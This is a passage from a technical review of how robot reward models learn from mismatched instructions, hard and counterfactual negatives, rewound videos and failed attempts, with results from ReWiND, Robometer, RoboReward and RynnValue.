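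With 256 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed 5.55 nats, which is less than the information in the scene alone. A perfect model would reach 5.55 and the scene-only scorer 5.39, so the two look almost identical. This limit does not apply to the ideal score.

A better formula wouldn't remove the limit. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that any method that guarantees a high-confidence lower bound for every kind of data can't get a bound above the order of $\log N$ from $N$ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the number of samples required therefore grows exponentially with the mutual information. Confirming 9.21 nats would take roughly 10,000 samples, and each further nat would multiply that number by about 2.7.

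### When random mismatches are hard, and when they are wrong

The shortcut disappears if all the episodes come from one scene. In LIBERO-Goal, the first frame looks much the same for all ten tasks, so a model has to use what the robot does to reject a shuffled instruction. This fits LOReL's results in simulation, where shuffled negatives alone were nearly enough.

A randomly chosen instruction can also be correct for the anchor episode, because datasets of this kind usually have few tasks. Suppose a dataset has 20 tasks with five episodes each. Of the 99 episodes other than the anchor, four show the anchor's own task, so 4% of random negatives are false negatives. In a batch of 32, each anchor has 1.25 false negatives on average, and 78% of anchors have at least one. With ten equally common tasks, about one random negative in ten is false.

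The loss penalizes these pairs heavily even when there are few of them, as it does with the repeated annotations in LIV's batches. The image study of easy and hard negatives found that the very hardest negatives lowered performance, possibly because too many of them were images from the anchor's own class.

Nair and colleagues' check for identical text misses different wordings of one task. Debiased contrastive losses instead correct the average. Let $\rho$ be the share of random draws that are really matches, and let $e^{S/T}$ be the exponentiated similarity that goes into the softmax. Random draws are a mixture of true negatives and hidden matches, so the average over true negatives alone is

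$$\frac{\text{average over random draws}-\rho\times\text{average over matches}}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.04, and $e^{S/T}$ averages 10 for true negatives and 400 for matches. Random draws then average $0.96\times10+0.04\times400=25.6$, and hidden matches account for more than 60% of that. Subtracting 16 and dividing by 0.96 recovers the true-negative average of 10. The loss uses this corrected average instead of the raw one.

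The correction requires a good estimate of $\rho$ and does not identify which pairs are mislabeled. In a small batch, the subtraction can give a negative number, so the loss also needs a minimum value.

### Tests of word order, verbs and reversed video

If a model learns little about actions from random mismatches, models trained with InfoNCE on very large collections of captioned images and videos should have the same weakness. Several groups have tested this by changing a caption's word order or verb, or by playing the video backwards.

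In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave image-text models an image and two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and tested whether they chose the correct one. When a verb linked the two things in the caption, CLIP was right 61% of the time and BLIP 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

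Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled the words in every caption of a standard test in which the model has to find an image's caption among those of 5,000 images. BLIP still ranked a right caption first for 69% of the images, down from 81%, and CLIP for 34%, down from 50%. CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers, which is too much to call marginal, as they do. Still, matching on this scale clearly requires much less than understanding the sentence. Their explanation is that ordinary datasets contain few images whose captions use similar words to mean different things, so a model can get a low contrastive loss without using word order.

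*Verbs in Action* (Momeni, Caron and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to verbs, because few captions in a batch describe a similar setting with a different verb. It reports results on a test where a model chooses among five captions for a video.

| Model | Four random wrong captions | One of the four has only its verb changed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.1% | 64.1% |
| A CLIP-based model trained further on video | 96.2% | 73.7% |

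A model that always rejected the random captions but ignored verbs would score 50% in the right-hand column. CLIP scores higher, so it does use verbs, but far less reliably than its 91% suggests. Someone who tested a reward model only on random mismatches could be misled in the same way.

Wang, Blume and colleagues (2023), in *Paxion*, tested three video-language models. In one test, the model chose between a video's caption and the same caption with the verb replaced by its opposite, such as "falling" and "rising". In another, it chose between a video and the same video reversed. The models did well on a control test in which the altered caption had the wrong object, but they mostly scored near 50% on the verb and reversal tests.

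Wang and colleagues then trained a small added network on clips from the same sources, first with the ordinary contrastive loss and then with opposite verbs and reversed videos as extra negatives. The table gives accuracy averaged over the verb and time tests.

| Model | Before | Ordinary contrastive training | With the extra negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 51.3% | 67.7% | 85.9% |
| CLIP-ViP | 57.0% | 59.2% | 75.4% |
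| Singularity | 48.9% | 55.3% | 73.5% |

People averaged 89%. The last two columns use the same model and source of clips, so comparing them gives the best evidence here that the choice of negatives is the problem. But some of the gain probably comes from training on extra negatives of exactly the kinds used in the tests.

Newer models do better but have not overcome the problem. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which is built on a large vision-language model, on 990 clips from RTime. That dataset, described in *Reversed in Time* (2024), contains videos of actions with a clear direction, along with reversed copies that serve as hard negatives. When the model searched only the forward clips, it ranked the right one first for 89.5% of captions. When the reversed copies were added, this fell to 55.5%. A model that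 ignored direction would get about 45%.

They traced the problem to the video embeddings. The embeddings of a clip and its reversed copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, while those of the two captions were more than twice as far apart. For a drawer, this would mean that the model distinguishes the words "open" and "close" fairly well but barely distinguishes videos of the two actions.

All 20 video question-answering models in *RTime-QA* (2025) also answered less accurately about reversed videos than about forward ones. This may be because the models rely on what usually happens, but reversed videos can also look unnatural, which makes the result harder to interpret.

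### The same pattern in robot reward models

*CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar test of Robometer, the robot reward model that did well at telling successes from failures in *TOPReward*. The researchers took 3,584 attempts at opening a drawer and rescored them under different instructions. Every score fell sharply under an unrelated instruction, so Robometer could easily reject that kind of mismatch. But under the original instruction, "open the middle drawer", it gave an average success probability of 0.68 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 0.62 to attempts on the wrong object. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-object attempt only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

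Some of the attempts came from policies trained to raise Robometer's score, which may have made the mistakes harder to detect than usual. However, RoboReward-8B, another robot reward model, had the same trouble with these attempts. When the instruction was "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to attempts that opened the top drawer.

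Some models fail to reject even an unrelated instruction. In the small test from *ProgressCompass*, the correct progress for a video paired with an instruction from another domain was zero throughout. The progress model Robo-Dopamine was off by 49 points out of 100 on average, and ProgressLM by 25. A third model, VLAC, correctly gave zero, but it gave a strongly negative value when the instruction was right. Random mismatches are therefore probably still worth including in training. However, as *CriticHack* concludes about the drawers, teaching a model which object the instruction means would require examples of the same action on a different object.

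## Harder mismatches: same scene, same episode and rewritten instructions

The wrong instruction in a mismatched pair must fit the scene, or a reward model can reject the pair without using the robot's actions. A program can take such an instruction from another episode in the same scene or another part of the same episode. If the dataset has no suitable instruction, a language model can write one.

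### Drawing from the same scene or episode

All four instructions for the example desk fit the scene, but some are still easy to reject. When the video shows the drawer opening, "move the stapler" is wrong because the arm never goes near the stapler. "Close the drawer" names the object the arm handles, so the model has to check which way the drawer moved. In *PixL2R*, Goyal and colleagues mostly took wrong descriptions from tasks with a different object in the same scene, so a model could still reject most of them by checking only which object the arm handled.

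Many datasets have no second instruction for the same scene that could be used to make a mismatched pair. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories, and Lee and colleagues point out that most demonstrations in one of its datasets may show a single task in a single scene.

Long episodes can supply harder mismatches if annotators have divided them into steps. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings, with steps like taking a spoon out of a grey bowl and then putting it into a yellow one. Pairing the first clip with the second instruction gives an example labelled 0, because the spoon isn't in the yellow bowl yet. The reverse pairing is riskier because the second clip ends with the spoon out of the grey bowl, so a model that scores clips by how they end could reasonably count the first step as done.

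Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tried same-episode negatives in an extension of LEARN, the reward model for Montezuma's Revenge. They took each wrong instruction from a different section of the same recorded game and built a dataset of 12,000 pairs, half matched and half mismatched. They also replaced LEARN's action counts with 15 frames from each clip.

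The extended model classified 67% of pairs correctly, compared with about 82% for the original LEARN model. These figures aren't comparable because both the inputs and the negatives changed. Some of LEARN's negatives were random action counts, which LEARN could probably reject without the description.

Some of the new negatives were probably mislabeled too. Each of the 20 games supplied about 135 clips, and a player climbs many ladders in one game, so "climb down the ladder" can be true of several clips. But if a fifth of the negatives were really matches, a perfect judge would still score 90%, so mislabeling alone is unlikely to explain the 67% score.

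Agents that received the extended model's score in addition to the game's own reward completed about 1,760 episodes on average, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN. Cao and colleagues changed both the inputs and the negatives, so the gain may not come from the negatives. The result still suggests that a model can be less accurate on a harder set of pairs and give a more useful reward.

### Writing an instruction that the video fails

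A counterfactual instruction is a new instruction for an existing video, worded so that the video fails it or only partly fulfils it. Lee and colleagues generated these in bulk to train RoboReward, a reward model that scores whole episodes from 1 to 5. They took up to 1,200 successful demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, corrected the spelling and grammar of the instructions, and then used two language models:

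1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second of the video and describes the scene, the robot's movements and the final state.
2. Working from this description, GPT-5 mini plans instructions that the video would fulfil to four different degrees.
3. Qwen3, a smaller model, writes one command for each degree, starting with the worst match.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and their scores, rejects inconsistent sets, and compares each remaining pair with the video. Only pairs that pass stay in the dataset.

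The scores follow a fixed rubric based only on the final state. The examples below are for a video in which the arm puts a stapler in an open drawer, with the stapler's hinge facing the back.

| Score | Meaning | Instruction that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | "Close the drawer" |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | "Stand the stapler upright at the corner of the desk" |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed | "Put the stapler in the drawer and shut the drawer" |
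| 4 | One minor requirement missed | "Put the stapler in the drawer with its hinge facing forward" |
| 5 | Everything satisfied | "Put the stapler in the drawer" |

The planning prompt has several rules that reduce mislabeling. Each instruction must use visible objects, ask for something that wasn't already true at the start, and not be an easier version of the original. The last rule would exclude "touch the drawer handle" for a video of the drawer opening, the false negative that random shuffling produces on the example desk.

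The rubric also allows partial credit for instructions that are partly true. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, Lee and colleagues give the example "place pepper in the shelf", which would earn some credit because the robot did move the pepper. A binary label could only mark that pair as right or wrong.

A separate step, clipping, keeps the original instruction and cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point. For example, a clip of the drawer video might stop with the gripper on the handle and the drawer still shut. Shuffling never produces this kind of pair, where the instruction is right but the task is unfinished. GPT-5 mini checks the scores of these clips too.

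The training data also include 7,337 episodes from RoboArena, which contain real failures. In RoboArena, people ran robot policies on tasks of their own choosing and scored the results. Lee and colleagues used the full training set of 45,072 pairs to fine-tune the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model.

### Removing the synthetic failures

To test the models, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 examples. No task description appears in both the training and the test data. A person checked each example and discarded it if the video didn't justify the score. Lee and colleagues measured mean absolute error, the average difference between the predicted score and the correct one.

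They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on three mixtures. The table adds the same model before any reward training.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena part |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or rewritten instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the test examples but has little effect on the overall benchmark figure, which gives 23 datasets equal weight in its average. The first column therefore mostly measures performance on Open X-Embodiment.

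Training on that collection's successes alone made the model much worse than leaving it untrained. In that mixture, every video from Open X-Embodiment has a score of 5, so the model can learn to give a 5 to anything that looks like one of them. If the five scores were equally common in the test, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2, which is lower than the model's 1.450.

Adding the rewritten instructions brought the error down to 1.075, about the same as the untrained model's. Only the mixture that also included clipped videos clearly improved on the untrained model. Lee and colleagues didn't train a model with clipping but no rewritten instructions, so we don't know how much the rewritten instructions contribute once clipping is present.

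They conclude that RoboArena's real failures are not enough for broad generalization. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the mixture without synthetic failures still contained thousands of Open X-Embodiment successes, which may have hurt the model's performance. A model trained on RoboArena alone would be a fairer comparison.

The improvement appears on low-scoring test examples from Open X-Embodiment that came from the same pipeline as the training examples, so a model could do well by learning artifacts of that pipeline. For example, if the rewritten instructions tend to be more elaborate than the originals, a model could guess from the wording alone that the score is below 5. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk by cleaning up the original instructions and asking for the same style in the new ones. Testing a model given only the text would show how much of the cue remains.

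The results for other models suggest that the labels also reflect GPT-5 mini's judgment. On the Open X-Embodiment part, where GPT-5 mini helped write and check the labels, its error was 0.683, far lower than the 0.894 for the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. On RoboArena, where people assigned the scores, GPT-5 mini's error was slightly higher than Qwen3-VL's, at 0.862 compared with 0.847. The two parts differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

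On RoboArena, the three trained models have nearly identical errors. The one trained without synthetic failures has the lowest, but the gap of 0.016 is too small to mean much. All three trained on real failures from the same type of robot, so the synthetic ones may have had little to add. Testing whether rewritten instructions can replace real failures for a laboratory that has recorded none would require removing RoboArena from the training data but keeping it in the test.

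The planning rules may also explain a known weakness of RoboReward. According to *CriticHack*, Liang and colleagues showed that RoboReward gives high scores when the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. The prompt requires new instructions for scores of 3 and 4 to keep the original target object, and it suggests a completely different object for a score of 1. "Open the top drawer" for a video of a robot opening the middle drawer fits neither rule well, so the pipeline may rarely have produced examples like it.

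### When the wrong instruction is partly right

Harder mismatches tend to produce more false negatives. For the drawer-opening video, a program that always picked the most similar instruction might choose "touch the drawer handle" every time instead of one time in three, so every negative for that video would be mislabeled.

Kondoh and colleagues therefore choose wrong instructions that are neither too different nor too similar. Their classifier judges single moments. It takes an image, an instruction and the short run of actions that follows. To compare such a moment with another instruction $l'$, a program searches all the recorded moments with that instruction, $\mathcal{S}(l')$, for the closest one:

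$$S=\max_{(o',a')\in\mathcal{S}(l')} S_o(o,o')\,S_a(a,a'),$$

where $S_o$ is the similarity of the images and $S_a$ that of the actions. If the closest moment from "close the drawer" has an image similarity of 0.9 and an action similarity of 0.5, then $S$ is 0.45. The program labels the pair a negative only if $S$ falls between a lower and an upper limit.

This lets the label change during a trajectory. While the arm is still reaching for the handle, "close the drawer" may be above the upper limit, because opening and closing the drawer can start with the same reach. Once the arm pulls, the actions differ and the instruction can serve as a negative.

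Kondoh and colleagues also make negatives by replacing only the actions. In a third group, they replace both the instruction and the actions, using actions recorded under the new instruction when the arm was in a similar position. Suppose the image shows the desk, and the replacements are "move the stapler" and actions from a stapler episode. Those actions may be right for this image, or they may miss because the stapler is somewhere else. Kondoh and colleagues leave this third group unlabeled.

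They train on it with positive-unlabeled learning, a way to train a classifier from known positives and a pool that mixes positives with negatives. Let $D$ be the classifier's output and $\rho$ the share of the pool that really matches. Treating the pool as negative would give an average penalty of $\mathbb{E}_u[-\log(1-D)]$. As in the debiased contrastive losses, the remedy is to estimate the hidden matches' part of this from the known positives, assuming the two are alike, and subtract it:

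$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_-[-\log(1-D)]=\mathbb{E}_u[-\log(1-D)]-\rho\,\mathbb{E}_+[-\log(1-D)].$$

Suppose 30% of the pool actually matches, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for matches and 0.2 for mismatches. The average penalty over the pool is $0.3\times2.30+0.7\times0.22=0.85$. The hidden matches contribute 0.69 of this, more than four fifths, even though the classifier scores them correctly. Subtracting their contribution leaves 0.16, the penalty from real mismatches.

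A large model can exploit the subtraction. If it memorizes the training data, it can output 0.99 for every known positive and 0.05 for everything in the pool. The right-hand side is then $0.05-0.3\times4.61=-1.33$, although a penalty can't really be negative, and training would keep pushing it down. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fixed this by keeping the estimate at or above zero:

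$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nnPU}}=\rho\,\mathbb{E}_+[-\log D]+\max\!\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_u[-\log(1-D)]-\rho\,\mathbb{E}_+[-\log(1-D)]\Big).$$

The method needs a value for $\rho$, and *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that losses of this kind penalize negatives too little. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses pools in which the hidden positives are hard to separate from the negatives, as is likely in a pool of carefully chosen near misses.

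Kondoh and colleagues combined this loss with ordinary cross-entropy on the labeled pairs and a term that discourages outputs very close to 0 or 1. The reward is the sum of the logarithms of two classifiers' outputs: this classifier's and that of a second one trained to distinguish the demonstrators' actions from the policy's. They trained a policy on existing demonstrations with this reward and tested it in LIBERO-PRO, a simulation benchmark that alters familiar tasks. The table averages the results over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

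| Training | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Reward from the second classifier only | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| Plus labeled mismatches | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Plus the term against extreme outputs | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| Plus the unlabeled pairs | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Plus relabeled instructions when estimating future reward | 40.8% | 41.0% |

With 100 trials per test, each difference between two rows has a standard error of about 3 points. The unlabeled pairs raised success on changed tasks by 4.8 points and lowered it on moved objects by 3.5, but either change could be due to chance. The relabeled data as a whole raised success on changed tasks from 31.3% to 41.0%. That gain is less likely to be due to chance in the trials, although a second training run might give a different gap.

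In their ablation, Kondoh and colleagues either included the doubtful pairs as unlabeled data or dropped them. They never trained on these pairs as plain negatives, so the results don't show whether the positive-unlabeled loss prevented any harm.

These tests measure the policy's success, not whether the reward identifies a finished task, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. In example episodes, the learned advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice, was fairly low at the end. Kondoh and colleagues suggest this is because lifting the hand after placing an object has little to do with the instruction. They also saw a slight dip after the robot grasped a bottle, perhaps because some demonstrations put the bottle on a rack and others in a cabinet. One would expect both patterns from a score that measures how clearly an action indicates its instruction.

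### When a wrong instruction can teach completion

A hard mismatch changes the instruction but keeps the same video. Suppose an episode ends with the drawer half open, and its instruction is "open the drawer halfway". Several wrong instructions could be paired with this video, and a reward model can reject each one using a different cue.

| Wrong instruction | What rules it out |
|---|---|
| "Put the kettle on the stove" | There is no kettle. |
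| "Move the stapler" | The arm goes to the drawer. |
| "Close the drawer" | The drawer moves outward. |
| "Open the drawer fully" | The drawer stops halfway. |

Only "open the drawer fully" requires the model to check how far the robot opened the drawer. The robot moves the right object in the right direction, so only the outcome fails to match the instruction. RoboReward's instructions for scores of 3 and 4 sometimes create this kind of mismatch, as when the stapler is in the drawer but the drawer is still open.

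Even this pair can fail to teach completion. If the word "fully" appears only in mismatched pairs, the model can learn to give a low score to any instruction containing it, whatever the video shows. The training data also need videos of a fully open drawer, paired with the same instruction and a high score. Another problem is that a robot smoothly opening a drawer halfway when asked to doesn't look much like a robot losing its grip halfway through.

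That second kind of example keeps the instruction and changes the behavior. *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* (2020) did this for agents that follow written directions. A navigation model proposed up to 30 paths for each instruction, and the benchmark's success criteria determined which ones succeeded. The scoring model then had to pick the one successful path out of four for the same instruction.

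## Adding negatives that show unfinished or undone tasks

The navigation benchmark had a rule for deciding which paths succeeded, but robot videos rarely come with one, and large datasets contain few failures. Several reward models from 2025 and 2026 are therefore trained on mismatched instructions mainly to make them attend to language. Their examples of unfinished or undone tasks come from successful videos played backwards or from whatever failed episodes are available. Most also replace the match-or-mismatch label with a progress target, a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the task is complete at a given frame.

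### Zero progress for the wrong video

ReWiND, the reward model of Zhang and colleagues, learns from a matched video of $T$ frames by predicting $t/T$ at frame $t$. For an unrelated video, the target is zero at every frame. With $o_{1:t}$ for the frames seen so far and $l$ for the instruction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},l)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},l)^2.$$

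If the instruction is "open the drawer" and each video has ten frames, the targets are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 for the drawer video, and ten zeros for the stapler video.

The best possible score under this loss has a simple form. A squared error is lowest when the output equals the average target. Suppose a share $q$ of the training pairs with this video and instruction are matched, with an average progress target of $g$. The rest have a target of zero, so the best score is

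$$R^*=q\,g,\qquad\text{where}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{1-m}{m}\cdot\frac{p(l\mid\tau)}{p(l)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the video so far and $m$ is the share of training pairs that are random mismatches. A shuffled-pair classifier learns the logarithm of the last ratio. Mismatches determine $q$, and the progress targets determine $g$.

In the earlier example of clips cut from successful episodes, this ratio was 3.6 for a hand on the drawer handle and 3.8 for an open drawer. ReWiND uses mismatches for 20% of its videos, which gives a $q$ of about 0.94 for both, so the mismatches hardly separate the two videos. But if the hand usually reaches the handle halfway through the episode, $g$ is 0.5 for the first video and 1 for the second. The scores are then 0.47 and 0.94, compared with 0.78 and 0.79 for a classifier's best outputs.

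This only works if the model judges progress by what the frames show. In successful recordings, it could also predict progress by counting frames. ReWiND reduces every sequence to 16 frames, so the eighth frame of a video that runs from start to finish always has a target of one half. A model that had learned to count frames would keep raising its score while a robot stood still with its hand on the handle.

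### Playing the video backwards

Video rewinding makes counting unreliable. A program picks a frame $i$ in a successful video, discards everything after it, and appends the preceding $k$ frames in reverse order. The targets go down again as the video runs backwards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}}=\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},l)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],l)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2.$$

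For a ten-frame drawer video with $i=7$ and $k=3$, rewinding produces frames 1 to 7 followed by frames 6, 5 and 4. The targets rise to 0.7 and then fall to 0.4. If the gripper closed on the handle at frame 6, the new video shows it taking hold, letting go and backing away. This resembles the slipped grasp that shuffling never pairs with "open the drawer". LOReL swapped only the start and end images of an episode, while rewinding also includes the moment when progress starts to reverse.

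Frame 4 has a target of 0.4 whether the video reaches it forwards or backwards. A model can therefore fit both forward and rewound videos by recognizing where each frame belongs in a successful episode, but not by counting frames. However, every frame in a rewound video comes from a success, so rewound videos show a jammed drawer or a cup lying on its side only if a demonstration passed through that state.

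Some rewound videos are also physically impossible. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because a robot will never produce such a video for the model to score.

Each training video has an 80% chance of being rewound and, independently, a 20% chance of having the wrong instruction. In a batch of 1,024, about 205 videos are mismatched, 655 are matched but have a rewound ending, and 164 are matched and played normally. One rewound video in ten goes back only three frames, to imitate attempts that nearly succeed. Zhang and colleagues chose these proportions after small early experiments and didn't tune them much.

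### Successful videos and policy rollouts

ReWiND trains its reward model on 20 simulated tasks with five demonstrations each, plus about 356,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, and tests it on 17 other simulated tasks. One test measures how consistently the model's score rises over a successful video, using the rank correlation between score and time.

The other test is rollout ranking, which checks whether a model correctly orders failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at the same task. For each task, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy from scratch and kept two attempts of each kind from different points in its training. They ranked the three groups by the model's average score and compared that ranking with the true one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and swapping two neighboring groups gives 0.5. For example, a model would average 0.82 if it ranked 11 of the 17 tasks perfectly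 and made one such swap in each of the other six.

| Model | Correlation with time on successful videos | Rollout ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, trained further on the demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| ReWiND without Open X-Embodiment | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| **ReWiND** | **0.79** | **0.82** |
| ReWiND without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| ReWiND without paraphrased instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
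| ReWiND with the position of every frame marked | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Video-Language Critic and the version of ReWiND without Open X-Embodiment did about equally well on successful videos, but their results on rollouts differed widely. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Video-Language Critic, which was designed to train on failures as well but here was trained only on the demonstrations. Without failures, its ranking term rewards any score that rises from frame to frame, which may explain why it ranked attempts slightly worse than chance.

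The last row of the table supports the worry about counting. ReWiND normally marks the position of only the first frame. Marking every frame improved the correlation with time but made the ranking worse, as one would expect if the model were using position as a stand-in for progress.

Removing rewinding lowered the ranking score from 0.82 to 0.56. Removing the paraphrased instructions, which a language model wrote to vary the wording, lowered it almost as much. With two attempts per group, the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

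None of the ablations removes the mismatched videos, so the table doesn't show how much they contributed. Zhang and colleagues report confusion matrices, in which a model scores every test video against every test instruction. A model that distinguishes the tasks gives high scores along the diagonal, where the pairs match, and low scores elsewhere. ReWiND had the clearest diagonal of the models they compared. This is consistent with the zero-progress targets working, but other features of the model could also explain it.

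ReWiND also doesn't detect when a task is finished, so its online training needed a human judge. Zhang and colleagues considered giving the success bonus whenever the score passed a threshold, but the range of scores differed too much between unseen tasks.

### Comparing failed attempts with successful ones

Recorded failures can show states that rewinding can't, but they are hard to label with progress. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and then knocks it over, it isn't obvious what the target should be at each frame. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on comparisons. Its model takes one instruction and two videos, and predicts which video shows the instruction carried out better. If $z$ is the model's output, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$ when the first video is better and $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$ when the second is.

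The same network also predicts progress at each frame of the first video, and whether the task is finished. Progress serves as the reward, so the comparisons affect the reward only through the weights that the predictions share. The training pairs come from three sources:

| The two videos | Which counts as better | Progress targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at the same task with different outcomes | The more successful one | Rising for a success, usually none for a failure |
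| Episodes with different instructions | The one whose instruction is used | Rising for the match, zero for the other |
| One successful video, forwards and rewound | The forward one | Rising, then falling where the video runs backwards |

In half of the pairs with different instructions, both episodes come from the same dataset. Liang and colleagues did this to discourage the model from relying on a dataset's look, which would be enough to reject most random mismatches. Two episodes from one dataset can still show different rooms or objects, so these pairs are harder on average but not always hard. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length to tell them apart.

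Robometer's training set has over a million episodes from people and 21 kinds of robot. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on videos they recorded at three universities and kept out of training. They measured ranking with Kendall's $\tau_a$, the share of attempt pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Without ties, a value of 0.31 means that 65% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%.

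| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress targets only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed episodes | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed episodes | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The model trained only on progress followed successful videos almost perfectly, yet its final scores were on average just 0.08 higher for successes than for failures. Someone who looked only at the first column would have no reason to add anything. (The appendix gives that model a lower correlation of 0.81, averaged equally over six test sets. One robot's videos pull the average down with a correlation of 0.20.)

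Comparisons helped even before the model had seen a failure, and failed episodes helped further. In a smaller simulation experiment, the ranking score likewise rose from 0.63 to 0.74 with comparisons, then to 0.92 with failed episodes. However, the correlation with time in that experiment fell from 0.96 to 0.90 when comparisons were added.

### Removing the mismatched instructions

Robometer's appendix includes the ablation that ReWiND's paper lacks. Liang and colleagues removed one source of comparisons at a time and remeasured how well the model ranked attempts.

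| Comparisons used in training | Ranking on real videos | Ranking in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.643 | 0.919 |
| Without different instructions | 0.560 | 0.903 |
| Without different outcomes | 0.585 | 0.890 |
| Without rewinding | 0.480 | 0.815 |

Rewinding mattered most. Removing the mismatched pairs hurt the ranking of real attempts about as much as removing the failures did. This is surprising because, if the pairs only taught the model to tell instructions apart, they shouldn't help it rank several attempts at the same task.

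One explanation is that some real attempts fail because the robot goes for the wrong object, and telling tasks apart helps the model reject those attempts. In simulation, however, the researchers produced failures by adding random noise to the actions of successful demonstrations, so the robot usually still heads for the right object and then misses. Removing the mismatched pairs made almost no difference on these simulated failures, which fits this explanation.

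This evidence is weak. Two models trained without the comparisons between failures and successes, one from each of the last two tables, scored 0.54 and 0.585 on the same real videos. Details of training can apparently shift the score by around 0.05, which is not far below the 0.08 drop from removing mismatches. Liang and colleagues say that mismatches mainly affect how well the model uses the instruction, but they don't report a confusion matrix for the model trained without them, so the ablation doesn't test that claim.

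Robometer picked the better of two videos 97.6% of the time when the videos showed different tasks, and 82.5% of the time when they showed better and worse attempts at the same task. Guessing would give 50% on both. After training on both kinds of comparison, Robometer was still much better at telling tasks apart than at telling a good attempt from a poor one.

### Rejecting a mismatch in words

Zero progress is a somewhat arbitrary target for a video that doesn't match the instruction. The *RynnValue* model (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) does not need this target because it predicts the number of seconds left until the task is complete. If a robot finishes opening a drawer ten seconds into a video, the target at the four-second mark is six seconds. The score is the negative of this prediction, so it rises towards zero as the robot gets closer to finishing.

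RynnValue automatically replaces the instruction in 10% of its training examples with one from another episode. If the new instruction is to open a drawer, a video of a stapler moving across a desk doesn't show how long the robot would take to do that, so RynnValue skips the loss on remaining time for these examples. It keeps the loss on the time between consecutive frames, which doesn't depend on the instruction. The model also writes a short text about each video, and for the swapped examples the text has to end with "Match: No" and "Success: No".

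The mismatches therefore train the written judgment directly and affect the numerical score only through shared weights. When Huang and colleagues rank attempts, they use the answer to the match question to screen out mismatched pairs. If an instruction happens to be true of the new video, as "touch the drawer handle" is when the video shows the drawer being opened, the written label is wrong, but the model doesn't learn a false number of seconds.

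Huang and colleagues didn't test a version without the swapped instructions. In the closest ablation, they removed all written outputs, including the video description and the success judgment. This lowered the ranking score on Robometer's test videos from 0.704 to 0.622.

Changing the order of frames had a far larger effect. RynnValue trains on many scrambled sequences, and on others that mostly run forwards but sometimes step back, which is a more thorough version of rewinding. Without these reordered sequences, the ranking score fell to 0.159. It fell to 0.207 when the frames were spaced evenly in time instead of irregularly. Both results suggest that a model trained on time-based targets will use a frame's position whenever it can.

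RynnValue seems to rank attempts about as well as Robometer, and Huang and colleagues reached its score without any comparisons between attempts. RynnValue's average is 0.704, against the 0.655 they list for Robometer, but these averages weight six test sets equally, and the whole lead comes from one set with only 27 videos. RynnValue scored 1.000 on that set and Robometer 0.653. Over the other five, RynnValue averages 0.645 and Robometer 0.656.

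### Videos that stop early

*ProgressCompass* includes a small test with 15 videos. Some stop before the task is done, some show a robot doing more than the instruction requires, and some are paired with an unrelated instruction. On the videos that stop early, Robometer's progress estimates were off by about 33 points out of 100, TOPReward's by 50, and those of the paper's own method by 7. With so few videos, only differences this large are informative.

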